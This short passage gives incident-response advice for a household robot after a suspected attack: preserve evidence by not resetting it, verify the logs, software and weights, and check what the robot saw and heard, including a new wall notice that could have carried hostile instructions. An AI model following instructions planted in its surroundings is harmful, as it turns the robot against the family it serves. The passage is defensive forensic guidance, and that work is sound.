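After a suspected attack, the family should leave the robot switched off and not reset it, because a reset might erase the evidence. The maker can then copy the logs and check that the software and weights are the versions it released. Matching versions do not rule out interference, so someone should also check what the robot could see and hear in the room when it went wrong, including any new notice on the wall.
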